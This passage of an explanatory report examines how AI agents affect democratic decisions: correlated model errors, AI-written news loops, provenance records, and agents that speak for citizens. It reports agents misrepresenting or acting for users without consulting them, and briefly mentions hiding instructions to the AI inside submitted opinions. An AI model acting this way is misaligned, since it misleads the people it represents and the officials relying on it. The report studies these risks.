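When a few voters follow the agent, the majority is right slightly more often, because the agent is more accurate than those voters would be on their own and the other voters can usually outvote them when it is wrong. With 30 followers, the average voter's accuracy rises from 60% to 69%, but the majority is wrong almost five times as often as with none. A survey that tested voters individually would show the rise in average accuracy but miss the increase in wrong majority decisions.

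Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, gives a general limit for groups in which each voter copies a single source with some probability and otherwise relies on their own judgment. Let Δp be the gap between a voter's chance of picking the right option unaided and their chance of picking the wrong one. However bad the source is, a large enough group will still almost certainly get the right answer if the probability of copying is below

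Δp ÷ (1 + Δp).

For voters who are right 60% of the time, Δp is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the limit is 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or one voter in six. For voters who are right 52% of the time, it is about one in 26. The limit is therefore lowest on hard questions, where unaided voters do barely better than chance. In October, 8% of US adults were asking chatbots about the midterms. That share falls between the two limits, but asking a chatbot about an election is very different from voting as it suggests.

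### What voters already have in common

Voters are not independent even without AI. A secret ballot stops them from copying each other's votes, but they still read the same newspapers, follow the same parties and hear the same misleading claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later version of the theorem that allows for these shared influences. Larger groups still do better in it, but their reliability levels off at roughly the chance that the shared evidence supports the right answer. If that evidence is misleading on one question in ten, even a huge electorate without AI will be right only about 90% of the time. The 98% in the example is therefore too high a baseline for real voters.

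The majority's accuracy also depends on how competent the voters are. If the 101 voters are each right 51% of the time, their majority is right about 58% of the time. If a common misconception brings each of them down to 45%, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. If those misinformed voters all followed an agent that is right 90% of the time, their majority would also be right 90% of the time. Shared reliance on an agent is harmful when citizens would have judged reasonably well without it.

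Newspapers and parties have an advantage over a single agent because they pull voters in different directions. Competing agents might do the same. Suppose the 30 followers divide evenly between two agents that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. Both agents are then wrong on only 1% of questions, and the majority is again right about 98% of the time. But if the second agent is also wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, the figure falls to about 95%. Competition therefore protects voters less when different companies' models make the same mistakes more often.

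### How often models make the same mistakes

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. When models came from the same company, their wrong answers matched more often. The same was true of more accurate models, even from different companies, so models may become less varied as they become more accurate.

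These figures show that a second model is a weaker check on the first than it seems. They don't show that models are more alike than voters are, because people who get such questions wrong may also tend to pick the same tempting option.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how strongly AI models' errors are correlated. They had 28 models accept or reject items in four tasks: verifying facts, checking mathematical solutions, reviewing computer code and spotting common misconceptions. For freely downloadable models from different families, the underlying correlation between two models' errors was about 0.6, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly correlated. Asking the same model again was almost useless, because the correlation between its errors was typically close to 1.

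Their mathematical model also gives the error rate that would remain if one took a majority vote among infinitely many models, each right with probability *p* and with errors correlated at *ρ*:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) ÷ √*ρ*).

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability under the bell curve, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. For models that are right 80% of the time with a correlation of 0.6, the majority's error rate cannot fall below Φ(−0.84 ÷ 0.77), or about 14%, however many models are added. A single model would be wrong 20% of the time. If the errors were unrelated, the majority's error rate would fall towards zero as models were added.

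Models also make similar errors in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. These models are also much older than the ones people use now. Still, by this measure, consulting all three would add little to consulting one.

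The same study is one of the few to look for signs that the models' errors have spread to people. Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but no more than would be expected if the forecasters were simply getting closer to the truth. This is only weakly reassuring, because the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it measured, and Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the three models, so they had little reason to defer to the models.

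Before ChatGPT existed, those forecasters also tended to overestimate the likelihood of events in the same subject areas as the models. This could be a coincidence, since there are only five areas to compare, but the models may have learned their mistakes from human writing. If so, an agent might reinforce errors that voters already share more often than it introduces new ones.

### Asking a second chatbot

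A voter who asks several chatbots and trusts the majority can get less accurate answers than one who relies on the single best model, though voters may not know which model that is. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from October 2026, found that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of its questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but correct models were often outvoted because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

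Agreement between chatbots is also easy to misread. Suppose three chatbots are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and all give the same answer. If their errors are unrelated, the odds that the answer is right are 4 × 4 × 4 to 1, a probability of about 98.5%. If they always make the same mistakes, the probability is only 80%. The voter sees three matching answers in both cases. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites experiments in which people often treated related signals as independent, so many voters would probably feel 98.5% sure when they should feel 80% sure.

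Advisers can disagree often and still be reliable as a group. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that a panel of 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, would split with at least two on each side about 61% of the time, but its majority would almost never be wrong. If chatbots agree on nearly every difficult question, there is therefore some reason to suspect that they share their errors.

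### Political opinions and the range of ideas

Condorcet's theorem applies to questions with a right answer, such as whether new routes would shorten bus journeys. Whether shorter journeys are worth another half cent of sales tax depends partly on what voters value, and philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the problem in politics is often that the question is ambiguous. In a presidential election, for example, voters may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences.

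Even on political questions with no right answer, where the majority can't be wrong, shared models could give one company's choices more influence than any citizen has, or reduce the range of positions that people come across. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns before Sweden's 2026 election. They had six models write essays, speeches, letters and other texts in Swedish on 107 policy proposals, and scored each text's stance from strongly against to strongly for.

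Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles. GPT most often wrote balanced text, its usual response on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok differed most, particularly on migration, crime and gender. For instance, it usually supported making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five were close to neutral on average. The Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, were numerically closest to all six models, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically reliable.

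The prompts probably account for some of the similarity. Even the neutral version could ask for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites support, and no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal. Another AI model scored the texts, and the planned check by human readers was not complete. Still, the study suggests that voters who choose different products will sometimes get texts with different political leanings, though less often than the number of products implies.

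*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, from January 2026, found that all the models it tested agreed on several disputed matters, including that Ukraine is justified in its war with Russia and that US foreign policy is imperialist. The models differed on other issues, and five changed position when the researchers reworded the question.

Personalisation could make agents' advice less similar. When Bruinsma and colleagues told the models which side to take, the models complied in at least 83% of cases, so a user's instructions usually override the default position. If an agent gives supporters of Measure B reasons to vote yes and opponents reasons to vote no, it advises both badly, but the effects on the vote count roughly cancel out. Personalisation helps less with factual errors, because two agents that frame the measure in opposite ways can still take its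 cost from the same mistaken page.

It is harder to establish whether models narrow the range of ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers formed just two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models. They found one dominant idea, the river, which appeared in 80.5% of answers, and many rare ones.

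Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that answers to the same prompt can score as very similar even when they express different ideas, which explains much, but not all, of the reported sameness. But neither team collected metaphors from people, many of whom would presumably also think of a river. Prompting the models differently made their answers more varied, so at least some of the sameness is easy to reduce.

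Similarity between models is sometimes good. For example, every model should give the same correct deadline for registering to vote. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) limits its concern to what Peterson (2025) called *knowledge collapse*, a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. On this view, similar answers become harmful when people also stop using alternatives, such as libraries, because a chatbot is easier.

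### Agents that influence each other

Testing models one at a time could miss biases that appear only when agents interact. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery et al., 2024) demonstrated this with the naming game, in which two randomly paired agents each choose a word from a short list without seeing the other's choice. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent has a record of its past rounds and uses it to predict its next partner's choice.

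Over many rounds, the whole group settled on one word, although no agent could see the whole group and none had instructions to agree. The group sometimes settled on a word that agents were unlikely to choose on their own. Ashery and colleagues call this *collective bias*.

Suppose, for example, that agents pick "A" or "B" equally often on their first turn, but after a mismatch they are slightly more likely to give up B than A. Out of every ten mismatched pairs, six agents might switch from B to A and four from A to B, so A gains two agents. This small gain recurs each round until nearly every agent uses A. An auditor who asked each agent for its first choice would find no preference.

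Political debate between agents could have a similar hidden bias. Taubenfeld and colleagues (cited in Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*) gave agents opposing political positions and found that they drifted towards the underlying model's views as they debated. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports that groups of language models start discussions with about a third of the diversity of human groups, which is a problem for any plan to have agents deliberate for citizens.

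The naming game supports only limited conclusions. Its words have no meaning, agents gain points only for matching, and no evidence within the game could show that one word is better than another. Agents that check facts against documents can be guided by those documents as well as by each other. The experiment shows that testing agents individually isn't enough to detect collective bias, but it doesn't show how large that bias would be in political work, which agents still rarely do together.

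### How one page becomes three sources

Agents also influence each other without ever meeting, through what they publish. An agent that writes a web page adds to the material that other agents retrieve. With Measure B, an invented but realistic chain might look like this:

1. The county's fiscal analysis estimates the annual cost at between $8 million and $14 million.
2. An agent that writes a neighbourhood newsletter shortens this to "$14 million".
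3. An AI-written local news site retrieves the newsletter and publishes a story with the same number, but no link.
4. Another agent compiles a voter guide and takes the cost from the news story.
5. A voter asks their own agent about the cost. It finds the newsletter, the story and the guide, and tells the voter that three sources agree on $14 million.

The error began in the newsletter, and the story and the guide repeated their sources accurately, so the three pages together are no stronger as evidence than the newsletter alone. Restoring the full range in the newsletter doesn't correct the other two pages. If they keep the old number, an agent that counts pages will still prefer it by two to one.

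Parts of this chain have already occurred. In the Burke County case described earlier, ChatGPT repeated a mistake from a partly AI-written website. But its answer didn't then appear on new pages that seemed to confirm the error, which would have completed the loop. The evidence for complete loops still consists mostly of scenarios.

Marchal and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent writing a report on market sentiment mistakes a fictional story about a company's collapse for news, and other AI systems repeat it. An agent with access to financial markets could make the story look true by trading on it. A dishonest operator could also spread a false story deliberately by having several agents publish it as though they were separate sources.

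In *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, Wihbey (2024) argues that models learn from records of what people used to think, while democracy depends on people discovering and voicing preferences they have not expressed before. If models gradually shape what people want, and developers then train new models on what those people write, the new models would learn partly from the influence of earlier ones. With each round, AI would appear to match public opinion better. This argument is conceptual and would be hard to test, because nobody can observe what the same public would have wanted without AI.

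### How much news AI writes

How often false confirmation occurs depends partly on how much of the material agents retrieve is AI-written. Marchal and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Russell and colleagues that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of published US news articles. The share has probably grown since.

If those articles were spread evenly, an agent that retrieved five news stories would have about a 38% chance of including at least one with AI-written text (1 − 0.91⁵). But if it retrieved three, the chance that all of them contained AI-written text would be less than one in a thousand. Chains like the one about Measure B are therefore unlikely on a subject that hundreds of reporters cover, but more likely where AI-written articles cluster and human reporting is scarce, as it often is for a local ballot measure.

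The 9% also doesn't measure how much news is unreliable, because it combines stories in which a reporter used AI to tidy a paragraph with stories that a machine wrote from start to finish. When an agent weighs its sources, whether anyone checked the facts again matters more than who wrote the sentences. A reporter who attends the council meeting adds new evidence even if AI polishes the article, while a person who rewrites the newsletter by hand adds none.

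### Provenance records and protected human sources

A *provenance record* stays with a document and lists who made it, with what tools and from which sources. A digital signature can show whether anyone has since altered the document or the record. If the news story and the voter guide both listed the source of their cost figure, the voter's agent could trace them to the newsletter, count all three pages as one source, and perhaps then open the county's analysis. Marchal and colleagues want developers to test whether agents can check the provenance of information at every step and warn users when a signature is missing or invalid.

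For this purpose, a list of sources is more useful than a label that says "AI-written". The label would cast doubt on the polished report from the council meeting but not on the hand-copied newsletter. The list is harder to get, because software can automatically record which tool produced a text, but an author has to be honest about where a claim came from. Anyone can also retype a paragraph without its record.

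A signature proves only who published something, so a dishonest publisher can sign a false claim. As long as most pages carry no provenance record, agents that distrusted unsigned pages would penalise small publishers that can't afford the system as well as those with something to hide. Provenance records would therefore do more to prevent accidental repetition than deliberate deception.

The other proposal is to protect some sources from the loop. Marchal and colleagues call for "knowledge sanctuaries" that would keep people resilient as agents take over more of the work of producing knowledge. For a ballot measure, one version could be an archive of official documents, meeting recordings and local reporting that people compile and check against the original evidence. Agents could read it but not add to it. The voter's agent could then find the full range of $8 million to $14 million there,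 no matter how many other pages repeated the higher number.

No one has tested either proposal on political information at a large scale. An archive can also be wrong, and then every agent that relies on it will repeat the error, which is the problem the archive was meant to solve. If the county favours Measure B, for instance, it may choose estimates that support it. Several archives under separate control would be safer than one official version, but each would need people to attend the meetings, read the documents and correct the mistakes. Local newspapers do most of this work, and many are already short of money.

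## Agents that speak for citizens in public decisions

In the examples so far, voters have used agents to learn about Measure B and then voted themselves. An *AI representative* is an agent that states opinions, ranks options or deliberates in a person's name while that person is absent. It represents one citizen, unlike an AI politician, which runs for election by all voters. Voters have shown little interest in AI politicians. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) reports in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* that an "AI mayor" candidate in Tama City, near Tokyo, won 4,013 votes in 2018 but only 516 in 2022.

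### What faithful representation means

An AI representative is faithful if what it contributes matches its principal's own view closely enough for the decision at hand. But people's views change, so a standard of faithfulness has to specify which view counts:

- **The record standard:** the agent states what the person has said.
- **The current-view standard:** it states what the person would say if someone asked today.
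- **The considered-view standard:** it states what the person would say after hearing other people's arguments and thinking them over.

Suppose Dana told her agent in March that she opposed any increase in the sales tax. In June her car broke down, and she has taken the bus to work since. If someone asked her now, she would support Measure B, which would raise the sales tax to fund buses. If she spent an evening discussing it with her neighbours, she would learn that a sales tax takes a larger share of poor households' income, and she would want a different tax to pay for the buses. The council closes its consultation tonight. Under the record standard, the agent should oppose the measure. Under the current-view standard, it should support the measure, and under the considered-view standard, it should ask for one that uses a different tax.

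The record standard is the easiest to check, because anyone can compare the agent's comment with the transcript, but records go out of date. The current-view standard requires the agent to ask Dana or guess. The considered-view standard may appeal most to people who value deliberation, but it is almost impossible to check, because nobody knows where a discussion that never happened would have led. It also gives the agent the most room to substitute its own opinion, because the agent can attribute any departure from Dana's words to what she would have learned.

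Political theorists similarly distinguish delegates, who follow their voters' instructions, from trustees, who use their own judgment. Elected trustees depart from their voters' wishes in public, and voters can remove them for it, whereas Dana's agent would depart from her wishes in a comment she may never read.

Deliberation changes people's views. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements of common ground from people's written opinions and revises them in response to criticism. Groups were less divided afterwards. Anthis and colleagues had 746 US adults divide AI safety budgets among four priorities. On average, participants changed their preferred division by 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion themselves, and by 13.9 when an agent spoke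 for them. Some of that change is probably the normal variation in people's answers when they are asked the same question twice. Still, an agent that stuck to its principal's opening position would often have ended up defending a view the principal no longer held.

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose judging agents by results instead of words. On their definition, agents represent a group well if they lead to outcomes that the members would value as much as the outcomes of taking part in person:

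misrepresentation = the gap between the expected value of the outcome with the people present and with their agents present, in the worst case across the decision procedures considered.

An agent that speaks for a citizen doesn't need to copy exactly how that person talks, because style rarely affects a decision. But matching each of the person's remarks approximately may not be enough, because small errors can build up over several rounds.

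Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on written discussions among 2,290 people in the UK, in groups of three to five. They trained models to write participants' criticisms of a draft consensus statement. When they replaced one person's criticism, or everyone's, with those of their best-trained agents, the members' predicted agreement with the final statement barely changed. But the prediction came from another model, and the researchers acknowledge that only the people represented can confirm that an agent represents them faithfully. They built the agents to test decision procedures in simulation before using those procedures on people, and do not recommend the agents as substitutes for accountable people.

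The outcome test can also miss an agent's misrepresentation of one person when that person's input would not have changed the result. The mediator in this experiment tended to ignore unusual criticisms, so replacing a single dissenter's words made little difference, however badly the agent wrote them. Similarly, if Measure B passes by 60 votes to 41, an agent that votes the wrong way for Dana doesn't change the outcome, but she would still have good reason to say that it had misrepresented her.

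### How Habermolt works

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website on which AI representatives debate political, social and ethical questions. By the time of their analysis in May 2026, it had accumulated 159 agents, 140 debates and 2,404 opinions. A typical agent works as follows:

1. **Interview.** The agent chats with its user, asks one question at a time and saves what it learns in a text file, its memory. The same memory serves every debate.
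2. **Joining.** The user decides how often the agent wakes up. When it does, it looks through the open debates and joins those for which its memory seems sufficient, without consulting the user. A user can also send it to a particular debate, in which case it first conducts an interview on that topic.
3. **Opinion.** The agent writes two to four sentences in the user's name. Its instructions tell it to open with a clear claim, give the strongest reason next, and avoid hedging or presenting both sides. If the memory gives no clear signal, it should write that it has no clear position.
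4. **Ranking.** Agents read one another's opinions, may propose a consensus statement, and rank all the proposed statements. The site picks a winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares every pair of statements and has a procedure for breaking cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.
5. **Correction.** The user can edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking or a proposed statement at any time, and the site then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows the user one recent action that another AI model has flagged as likely to misrepresent them.

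The agent can therefore enter a debate that its user doesn't know exists, which lets the site expand participation beyond what people have time for. The quality of the memory matters so much for the same reason. When Dana's agent joins a debate about bus fares, the March conversation about taxes may be the only information it has about Dana's views.

### Opinions that sound alike

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each debate were by converting each text into a list of numbers that reflects its wording and meaning, then comparing the lists. The highest possible similarity is 1. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more similar on average (0.745) than those that followed a topic interview (0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all of those agents had a substantial memory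 of their users.

Agents with longer memory files wrote opinions that were slightly more like everyone else's (a correlation of 0.15). Users could also connect agents hosted elsewhere, which presumably ran on a wider range of models, but their opinions were just as similar to one another, with a similarity of 0.747. The most likely explanation is that when an agent's memory contains little on a topic, it writes what language models usually write about it, which differs little from model to model.

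The evidence for this is thin, however. Only 33 of the 906 opinions in the comparison followed a topic interview, and people who ask for an interview on a topic may have more distinctive views about it. Diversity is also a poor measure of fidelity. If 54 users agreed with each other, 54 similar opinions would represent them better than 54 random ones, even though the random ones would be more diverse. A better test would have the agent write an opinion before interviewing the user on the same topic, then compare the opinion with the user's answers, but Low and colleagues report no such test.

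Users' corrections show the errors more directly, though there were only 15 complaints to study. Some users toned down claims that were too strong, for example by describing AI as "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. Others added a consideration that the agent had left out or asked for plainer language. The instruction never to hedge probably contributed to the first two problems. Low and colleagues included it to bring out each user's real position instead of a bland summary, but many people's real positions include qualifications.

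### Agreement on vague statements

The winning statements were broadly acceptable but seldom specific. Low and colleagues compared the site's process with nine other ways of producing a statement from the same debates. Two AI judges estimated how often each participant would prefer a statement to a baseline written by a single model. They also scored how ready each statement was to put into practice, from 1 for a bare principle to 5 for a drafted policy.

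| Method | Preferred to the baseline (GPT judge, Claude judge) | Readiness for practice (GPT judge, Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own process | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| A single model told to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between representing everyone and giving policymakers something to act on. This makes sense, since nearly everybody can support "better public transport", but far fewer can support a half-cent tax starting in January. The size of the trade-off depends heavily on the judge, however. It is large with the GPT model as judge and small with the Claude model. The comparison also covered only ten debates and used no human judges.

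Anthis and colleagues also found that agents agree easily. In all 1,000 simulated discussions about rules for groups of AI agents, the agents reached agreement by the earliest point at which the discussion could end. The researchers then had the agents divide a fixed budget instead, because that task forced some disagreement. A council could therefore learn little from the fact that a thousand agents all agreed on a statement.

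### Users who never correct their agents

Of the 91 users whose Habermolt agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted, or they may never have looked at it. A public body that counts agents' comments as citizens' views would have to assume, without support from the data, that these users were satisfied.

Correcting an agent also usually improves only its future opinions, because the correction updates its memory but not what it has already written in other debates. If Dana's agent has joined thirty debates by the time she notices that it overstates her dislike of taxes, she has to find and fix the old opinions one by one, and the work grows with each debate the agent joins. A correction also doesn't show whether the agent made a mistake or the user changed their mind. If the agent made a mistake, it failed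 even by the record standard. If the user changed their mind, the agent met that standard but failed by the current-view standard, and its older opinions may have been accurate when it wrote them.

### How well models predict individual citizens

When an agent comments on a subject its principal has never discussed, it has to predict the principal's view. A *digital twin* is a model that predicts a person's answers from data about them. The reported accuracy of twins varies widely, partly because researchers measure it in different ways.

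The most direct way to test such a model is to hide some of people's choices and see whether it can predict them. A 2024 study in Gudiño-Rosero's thesis did this with 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians made between pairs of policy proposals during the 2022 presidential election. The researchers trained six models on half of the participants and tested them on the other half. The best model predicted 76.7% of the choices correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The models also usually did better than a simple rule that left-wing voters prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives prefer Bolsonaro's.

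In that test, the model had only a few facts about each person, such as age, education and political orientation, and none of their earlier choices, so it was predicting what people like them would choose. At 76.7% accuracy, an agent that made twenty choices for someone would get about five wrong. All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and more accurate for people with a college education than for people without one. These models are old, and newer ones may well do better.

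The same predictions were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The answers of a random 5% of participants explained about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other participants raised this to about 75%. Twins could therefore give a council a better picture of public opinion even though they are often wrong about the individuals they stand for. But this is a kind of poll, and the people represented by twins have not spoken for themselves in it.

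*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether detailed personal data makes digital twins more individual. Each twin drew on a person's answers to more than 500 questions, then answered new questions from 19 studies on politics, privacy, news and other subjects. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

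| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers score 0.629. Safe guesses score well on this measure. Suppose that half of a town answers 3 on Measure B and the other half answers 5. A twin that always answers 4 has an accuracy of 0.83, yet it can't tell supporters from opponents. The correlation measures how well the twins tell people apart, and 0.20 is low. The extra questions in the full data did improve the correlation, but they didn't bring the twins close to predicting what a particular person would say.

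Earlier work reported a "relative accuracy" of 88% for twins from the same collection. This is the twin's accuracy divided by how consistently people repeat their own answers. The adjustment is reasonable, because a twin shouldn't have to be more consistent than the person it represents. But it doesn't correct for safe guesses, and a citizen who read that an agent was 88% accurate would probably expect something quite different from what the figure measures.

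### What people think of their own agents

Anthis and colleagues measured whether people felt well represented. Each participant tried three ways of contributing to a budget: talking with four AI agents directly, giving an interview to an agent that then spoke for them, and giving an interview to a single AI system that wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction, out of 10, was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for being represented by an agent, and 6.1 for the single system.

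The researchers report that being represented by an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and taking part oneself, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire that people filled in after each process. When they compared all three processes, the agents closed only 58% of the satisfaction gap. Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, but nobody compared what an agent argued with what the person it represented would have argued.

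People preferred to speak for themselves, but the perceived accuracy of their agents explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction. One participant wrote that "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion", and another that the agent had been "steamrolled".

In 5,947 simulated budget discussions, agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, as did those running on Claude Opus 5 compared with those running on four other companies' models. Everyone's vote on Measure B counts the same, but a resident with a wordier agent or a better model could have more say over what the measure contains. Limiting how much each agent can write might help, though Anthis and colleagues have not tested this.

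### What citizens might lose by delegating

Even if agents became accurate and equally effective, some philosophers would object to letting them decide what to discuss (agenda-setting) or make the final collective choice.

Before anyone can vote on Measure B, somebody has to notice that the buses are too slow, persuade others that it matters and turn the complaint into a proposal. An agent that works from memory can extend concerns the person it represents has already expressed, but it doesn't experience slow buses itself. Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that new political ideas come from people who take part in public life, and that argument between opponents brings out information that would otherwise stay hidden. Agents are already starting to take on this work. Habermolt's agents choose which debates to join, and their instructions list a tool for starting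 new ones.

This objection is strongest against agents that infer what people care about. An agent that instead asked hundreds of passengers about their journeys might put on the agenda a complaint that nobody had raised at a council meeting, but the complaint would still have come from the passengers.

People who lose a vote have a reason to accept the result if they can see how the count produced it and can challenge the count. Lazar and Manuali point out that if a language model makes the final choice, the losers can't inspect or reliably repeat its decision. Habermolt partly avoids this problem because it counts rankings with the Schulze method, which is public, so anyone with the rankings can recount them. But a losing citizen could confirm the count and still doubt that the agents had ranked the statements as their users would have. Someone could also hide instructions to the AI in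 a submitted opinion, an attack that Gudiño-Rosero has studied in systems that write consensus statements.

Lazar and Manuali also value how taking part in politics changes people. Citizens who argue with opponents may come to see a question from the other side, and may give ground as a result. An agent can bring back a compromise, but the citizen it represents hasn't met anyone. If people could update their agents' instructions during the debate, they could reconsider their positions, but they still wouldn't meet their opponents. Inclusion also involves contact between people. If a neighbourhood that the council usually ignores sends agents to the hearing, the council learns what the residents want without anyone having to face them.

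The experiment by Anthis and colleagues supports this argument only in part. Participants liked speaking for themselves, but their discussion partners were AI agents. When asked to compare agent representation with a discussion among humans, which they had not tried, they split about evenly, so some people evidently don't miss talking with other citizens.

### The case for representing people who are now unheard

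The main reply is that democracies already delegate nearly every decision. A resident who votes for a council member every four years delegates thousands of decisions at once, including many on which they disagree. Lazar and Manuali accept that politicians often represent their voters poorly and that a good agent could follow one person's preferences more closely. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes a proxy that tracks every issue on the ballot and votes in real time, though the article warns against letting such tools erode people's democratic instincts.

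Without an agent, many people would realistically not take part in public consultations at all. A nurse on night shifts can't attend an evening hearing, and a recent immigrant may not follow the discussion. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that agents that know their users' preferences could attend consultations for them and so widen the range of views that governments hear. It doesn't recommend replacing people entirely, and expects that laws will have to protect human participation from competitive pressure to automate it. Participation can also be extremely slow. Tessler and colleagues cite the public consultations that reformed how the United States allocates donated kidneys, which doctors and patient groups praised but which took 20 years.

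This reply rebuts the case for banning all delegation, but it doesn't show that agents are as good as the representatives people already have. Council members act in public, answer questions and can be voted out. An agent is accountable only to the person it speaks for, and few of Habermolt's users ever corrected their agents.

It is also unclear whether agents would most help the people who are rarely heard. The Brazilian models were least accurate for people without a college education and for those who were not liberals, and people who write little online leave less data for a model to learn from. Atkinson and Saproza, by contrast, found that AI voting advice helped the least educated and least interested voters most. The difference may be that the German voters had stated their own positions on each issue, so the model had less to guess. If so, an agent that asks a night-shift nurse three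 questions about Measure B would represent her better than one that infers her answers from her age and postcode.

The Habermas Machine predicts how participants would rank its draft statements, but they write their own opinions, criticise the winning draft and vote on the revision. This takes about 15 minutes per question, far less than a public hearing but more than most people would spend on every item before a council. An agent could reduce the burden further by finding the few items that affect the citizen it represents, summarising the arguments and asking for a decision.

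Before the consultation closed, Dana's agent could have asked her whether she still opposed the tax. Her answer would have revealed her change of mind, though not what she would have thought after an evening with her neighbours. The council could also require each comment to show when the citizen last approved it, and count unapproved comments separately. Some people would never answer their agent's question. Their agents should then submit nothing, because a missing comment gives the council less information than a real one but doesn't mislead it about what they think.

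## Automated messages that misstate public opinion

Dana's agent may have misjudged her views, but she is a real person who chose to use one. A council reading comments on Measure B can't easily tell her comment from one submitted in the name of someone who has never heard of the measure. Councils read comments partly for arguments and information, which are equally useful whoever wrote them. But they also read comments to gauge public opinion, and comments are much less reliable for that purpose when they are so easy to automate.

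### What a full inbox used to show

Officials judge public feeling from how many messages arrive, how much the messages differ, and how much effort people put into sending them. Effort matters because most people have an opinion on a sales tax if asked, but the few who will spend an evening writing about it presumably care. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, describes this friction as part of the system in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. If AI removes the effort, he asks, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?"

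Suppose Measure B would seriously hurt 500 residents, while another 10,000 mildly dislike it. If a comment takes an hour to write, perhaps 300 people send one, nearly all of them from the seriously hurt group. If an app drafts and sends a comment in ten seconds, 3,000 people might use it, most of whom only mildly dislike the measure. The council sees ten times as much opposition, although nobody has changed their mind and every message is honest. The council can learn more from the larger count about how widespread the dislike is, but the count also depends on who was offered the app. If a campaign contacts only likely opponents, the council will receive only opposition from it.

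Differently worded letters are also weaker evidence than they once were that people thought about an issue separately. Staff can group identical form letters and treat them as one petition, but a language model can make every letter different at almost no cost. According to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a reprint from Fast Company, the advocacy software company CiviClick says its platform asks supporters questions, such as how a tax increase would affect their budget, and tailors an email to the answers. Such an email contains something real about its sender, but its distinctive wording doesn't show that the sender gave the issue much thought.

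### Whose message is it?

How much a message misleads officials depends mostly on what the named sender agreed to.

| Who produced the message | What the named person did | What a thousand such messages show |
|---|---|---|
| The citizen's own agent | Asked for it or approved it | Up to a thousand people hold the view, some of them weakly |
| A campaign's tool, for willing supporters | Agreed when the campaign asked | The same, but only among people the campaign chose to ask |
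| A campaign or impostor, without consent | Nothing | Nothing about what those people think |

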